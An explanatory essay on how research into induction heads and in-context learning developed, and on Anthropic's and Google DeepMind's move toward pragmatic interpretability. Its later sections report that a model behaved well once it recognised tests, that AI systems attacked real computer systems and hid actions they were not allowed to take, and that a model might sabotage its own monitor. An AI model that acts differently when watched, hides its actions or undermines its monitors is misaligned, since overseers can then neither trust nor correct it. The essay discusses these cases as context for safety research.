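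This result has some limits. The second model could still copy a little, both models had low accuracy, and the largest comparison used models with only 2.8 billion parameters. Reducing copying also raised the second model's overall loss, which was 3.76 at step 5,000, against 2.67 for the ordinary model.

### Why the results differ

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy and still found a large effect. Yin and Steinhardt's explanation is that earlier ablations also removed heads that carry function vectors. This may well apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who chose heads by prefix matching alone. But sparing every head that both matches prefixes and carries function vectors attributes those heads' effect to function vectors, when prefix matching may be part of how they work.

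The tasks differ as well. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the answer was always a label such as "Foo" or "Yes", which the model could find in its examples. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks call for a word that the prompt does not contain, so copying can help much less with them.

The choice of models may matter too. Seven of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models belong to the Pythia family, and Feucht and colleagues report that Pythia-6.9B was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for Llama-3-8B. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, found that models vary widely in how they use the same prompt. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, so that "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". One example turns "big one zud" into "zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". Following the definitions gives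 "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

Six of 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. Disabling heads that favored copying shifted the balance between the two answers but did not enable a model to produce the correct one. OLMo-2-7B began to beat chance on a multiple-choice version only after about 1.5 trillion training tokens, whereas the phase change in Anthropic's models was over by about 5 billion. Timing varies between models, but a gap this large suggests that some forms of in-context learning develop long after induction heads do.

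Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two others trained on the same data, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers and one that runs some layers twice. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt the other two models more than the ordinary one, both in few-shot tasks and in predicting later tokens. Function-vector heads also remained important. The share of in-context learning that induction heads explain may therefore depend on how a model is built.

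### How well the original claim holds up

Olsson and colleagues claimed only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls for tokens later in the context. On that measure, later experiments mostly support their claim, at least in models with up to 7 billion parameters. For few-shot learning, the evidence now favors function-vector heads as the main mechanism in many tasks, and induction heads seem to matter most when the answer is in the prompt.

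"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also allowed for other mechanisms that form during the phase change. Function-vector heads appear well after induction heads, so they fit better with the paper's warning that a constant in-context learning score can hide a change of mechanism.

A broader reading of "induction" also favors the paper's hypothesis, which covered any circuit with "the same or similar mechanism" that matches related things. Concept heads arguably qualify, but function-vector heads are harder to include because they carry a description of the task. Broadening the definition also makes it harder to think of an experiment that could disprove the hypothesis.

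In the AXRP interview, Nanda defended this broader reading. A model that represents similar things in similar ways can find relevant earlier text by looking for matches, without learning a separate rule for every pair. Nanda considered this a basic way for models to search their context, with literal copying as the simplest case. Redwood's results had persuaded Nanda that the strict circuit is real and important but probably only part of the explanation.

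Nanda thought the paper's sixth argument, which extends the findings from small models to large ones, was correct but called it "kind of cheating" and said "it doesn't deserve a number." Nanda gave more weight to the smeared-key experiment because it tests the proposed mechanism without relying on anyone's labels for heads, but said it does not prove that large models use the circuit in the same way. Nanda also recalled that major bugs in the code had forced the team to rerun experiments several times.

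The equal scores of small and large models still puzzled Nanda, who raised the possibility that many abilities found only in large models are too specialized to affect average loss much. Yin and Steinhardt's results two years later are consistent with that guess, since the heads that mattered most for few-shot tasks had less effect on the score.

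## What the authors did next, and their influence on the field

Six of the authors and one other founder now control Anthropic. Neel Nanda, one of the three core researchers, left the company and leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Both companies' interpretability teams have recently moved away from trying to reverse-engineer entire models, which was the aim behind the induction-head research.

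### Running Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), which cites Forbes, each of the seven co-founders now holds shares worth more than $20 billion. Six of them are the paper's last six listed authors, from Dario Amodei to Chris Olah, and the seventh is Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Dina reports that the co-founders decide how to vote a single special share, which carries 50.1% of shareholder votes. They can also name successors in ranked order, and keep the names confidential.

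Dario Amodei is still chief executive. Fortune (2025) listed Kaplan as chief science officer and said that Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety planning for highly advanced AI, reports to him. Komo, an online business directory, lists Brown as chief compute officer, McCandlish as chief architect and Clark as the lead on policy. The undated entry mentions a change made in early 2026. Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan led the work on Anthropic's training software at the time of the paper, so their current titles are fairly close to what they did then.

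Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, though he is not one of the seven. He co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, with Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger. In July 2026 Mann signed a letter from AI insiders to the US government.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Later in November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation for the most advanced AI. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators", who have much the same access to a company as its employees. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control how fast the most capable models advance. Anthropic has already started working with embedded evaluators.

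Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and that giving up its benefits would be a great loss. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Amodei calls the theory behind this the "Race to the Top". If one company adopts a responsible practice and attracts talented people because of it, other companies have a reason to copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested. He acknowledges that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

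StanislavKrym's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, highlighted the essay's news that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

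The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases a criticism on the same short lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In that case, the United States would lose its lead long before the work was done, so it would need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement, then resume slowly if China refused. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very advanced AI safely. Amodei doesn't give a figure, but a plan that relies mostly on domestic measures only works if the time needed is fairly short.

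### From induction heads to superposition

Amodei writes that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. In an earlier essay, he compared the goal to a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and hoped to have it before models became overwhelmingly powerful. Several breakthroughs had already convinced him that the field was on the right track.

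The induction head was an early success for this program. An essay on a Stanford University website, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also credits its discovery with improvements to state space models, including H3 and BASED. These models process text by updating a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token, which makes it hard for them to recall exactly what followed an earlier word. The essay cites the improvements in answer to people who doubt that interpretability has contributed to progress in AI. But they make models more capable, whereas Anthropic's researchers had hoped to make them safer.

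Extending the work beyond attention heads to the MLP layers was harder because many neurons there seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), with Elhage as first author, gave the best-known explanation. Anthropic published it six months after the induction heads paper. The team trained tiny networks to store artificial features in fewer dimensions than there were features. When each feature was present only rarely, the networks stored more of them by overlapping them, which caused some interference.

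If large models do the same, looking at neurons one at a time will not reveal much. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would have a single clear meaning.

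### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda has influenced the field partly through tools and teaching. He built TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting the internals of language models. He has about 50 former mentees, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile from MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. According to the same profile, he has become more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024.

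In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and five colleagues argued for a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that their team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that would show progress on that problem. They try the simplest methods first and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

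Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model was running. The model became less likely to treat the situation as a test, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

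In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Nanda (2025) said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been no use for this. The researchers only needed to know which direction in the model's activations to remove, not how the model recognized a test. One case can't show how often such a simple method will be enough, and in this case the researchers already suspected what they were looking for.

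The second reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. At first the team judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but Nanda felt that he learned little in the first half of that year, because nobody knew how much a better score mattered. The team learned more once they tried to use the technique for something. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

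Nanda and colleagues also point to changes in AI itself. The behavior that now matters most involves large models that reason at length and act over many steps in complicated environments, and most existing techniques struggle with it. But these models also let researchers directly study some safety problems that were only hypothetical before. For example, if a model were caught adding a security flaw to the code that monitors it, someone would have to establish whether this was sabotage or confusion. Nanda considers this a tractable problem for interpretability researchers, even if they end up solving it without looking at the model's internals.

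Nanda's team advises more researchers to take the pragmatic approach, but does not claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and accepts that it might succeed with more time and investment. The team says that much of what it proposes is not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. The approach still allows researchers to follow their curiosity, although the team aims to check after two weeks whether an open-ended project has found anything true and useful.

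### Anthropic follows a year later

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The induction-head research roughly fits that description. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

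Lindsey's reasons come largely from recent problems with models from Anthropic and other companies. Developers can often catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This increases the need for monitors that read a model's activations directly.

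AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, or which part of its situation led to the decision. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into these investigations.

The Anthropic team's program is broader than Nanda's. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalize, and wants to describe their thinking at several levels of abstraction, not only in terms of small components. Anthropic describes one technique, the natural language autoencoder, that trains Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, so a researcher can read a description of what the model is thinking without tracing a circuit.

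Both teams have changed their view of how much of a large model researchers can explain in time for the explanation to be useful, though neither says that the circuits found so far were wrong. The induction head illustrates the difficulty, since several years after the paper, researchers were still testing how much this one simple circuit contributes.

### The case for continuing the ambitious program

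Critics of the new approach think it gives up the main reason for doing interpretability. In *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a reader argues that a full understanding could provide guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. Pragmatic interpretability may only add to the effect of existing safety methods. Pragmatists answer that they do not expect any one method to solve the problem, and that partial understanding can still greatly reduce the risk.

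Another objection, from *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability methods, which take a lot of resources, with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. The critic argues that research will then survive if it scores well on the task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The critic thinks that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the explanation, and the network that writes it may describe thoughts the model never had. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants to use them as monitors.

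*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between Nanda's post and the researcher Leo Gao's more ambitious vision. It finds something important in both and agrees with the pragmatists that progress requires contact with actual behavior and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

The most optimistic challenge comes from Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors on *Zoom In*, who now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. If he is right, they can study a model's neurons directly, without first using a second network to untangle them.

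Part of the argument concerns a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. In *Zoom In* they presented it as an example of superposition, theorizing that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

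Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things.

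The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in the publicly available model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Many neurons that seem to do several unrelated things may have grown from one idea. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might see an arbitrary mixture. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the estimates depend on judgment, since a person has to decide which meanings count as related. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages change with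 the thresholds chosen.

The essay has attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

Superposition could occur in toy models without being common in real ones, so Elhage's experiments and Cammarata's could both be sound. If neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata thinks, researchers could return to the MLP layers that the induction-head team had to work around in 2022. They would still have to figure out how millions of neurons act together, which is much harder than labeling them.

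testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, describes further evidence from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. But testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't check whether the findings apply to the leading companies' private models, and goes back to Elhage and colleagues' original aim of anticipating harmful behavior. A description of what a neuron does on ordinary text may not hold in situations that nobody has tested.
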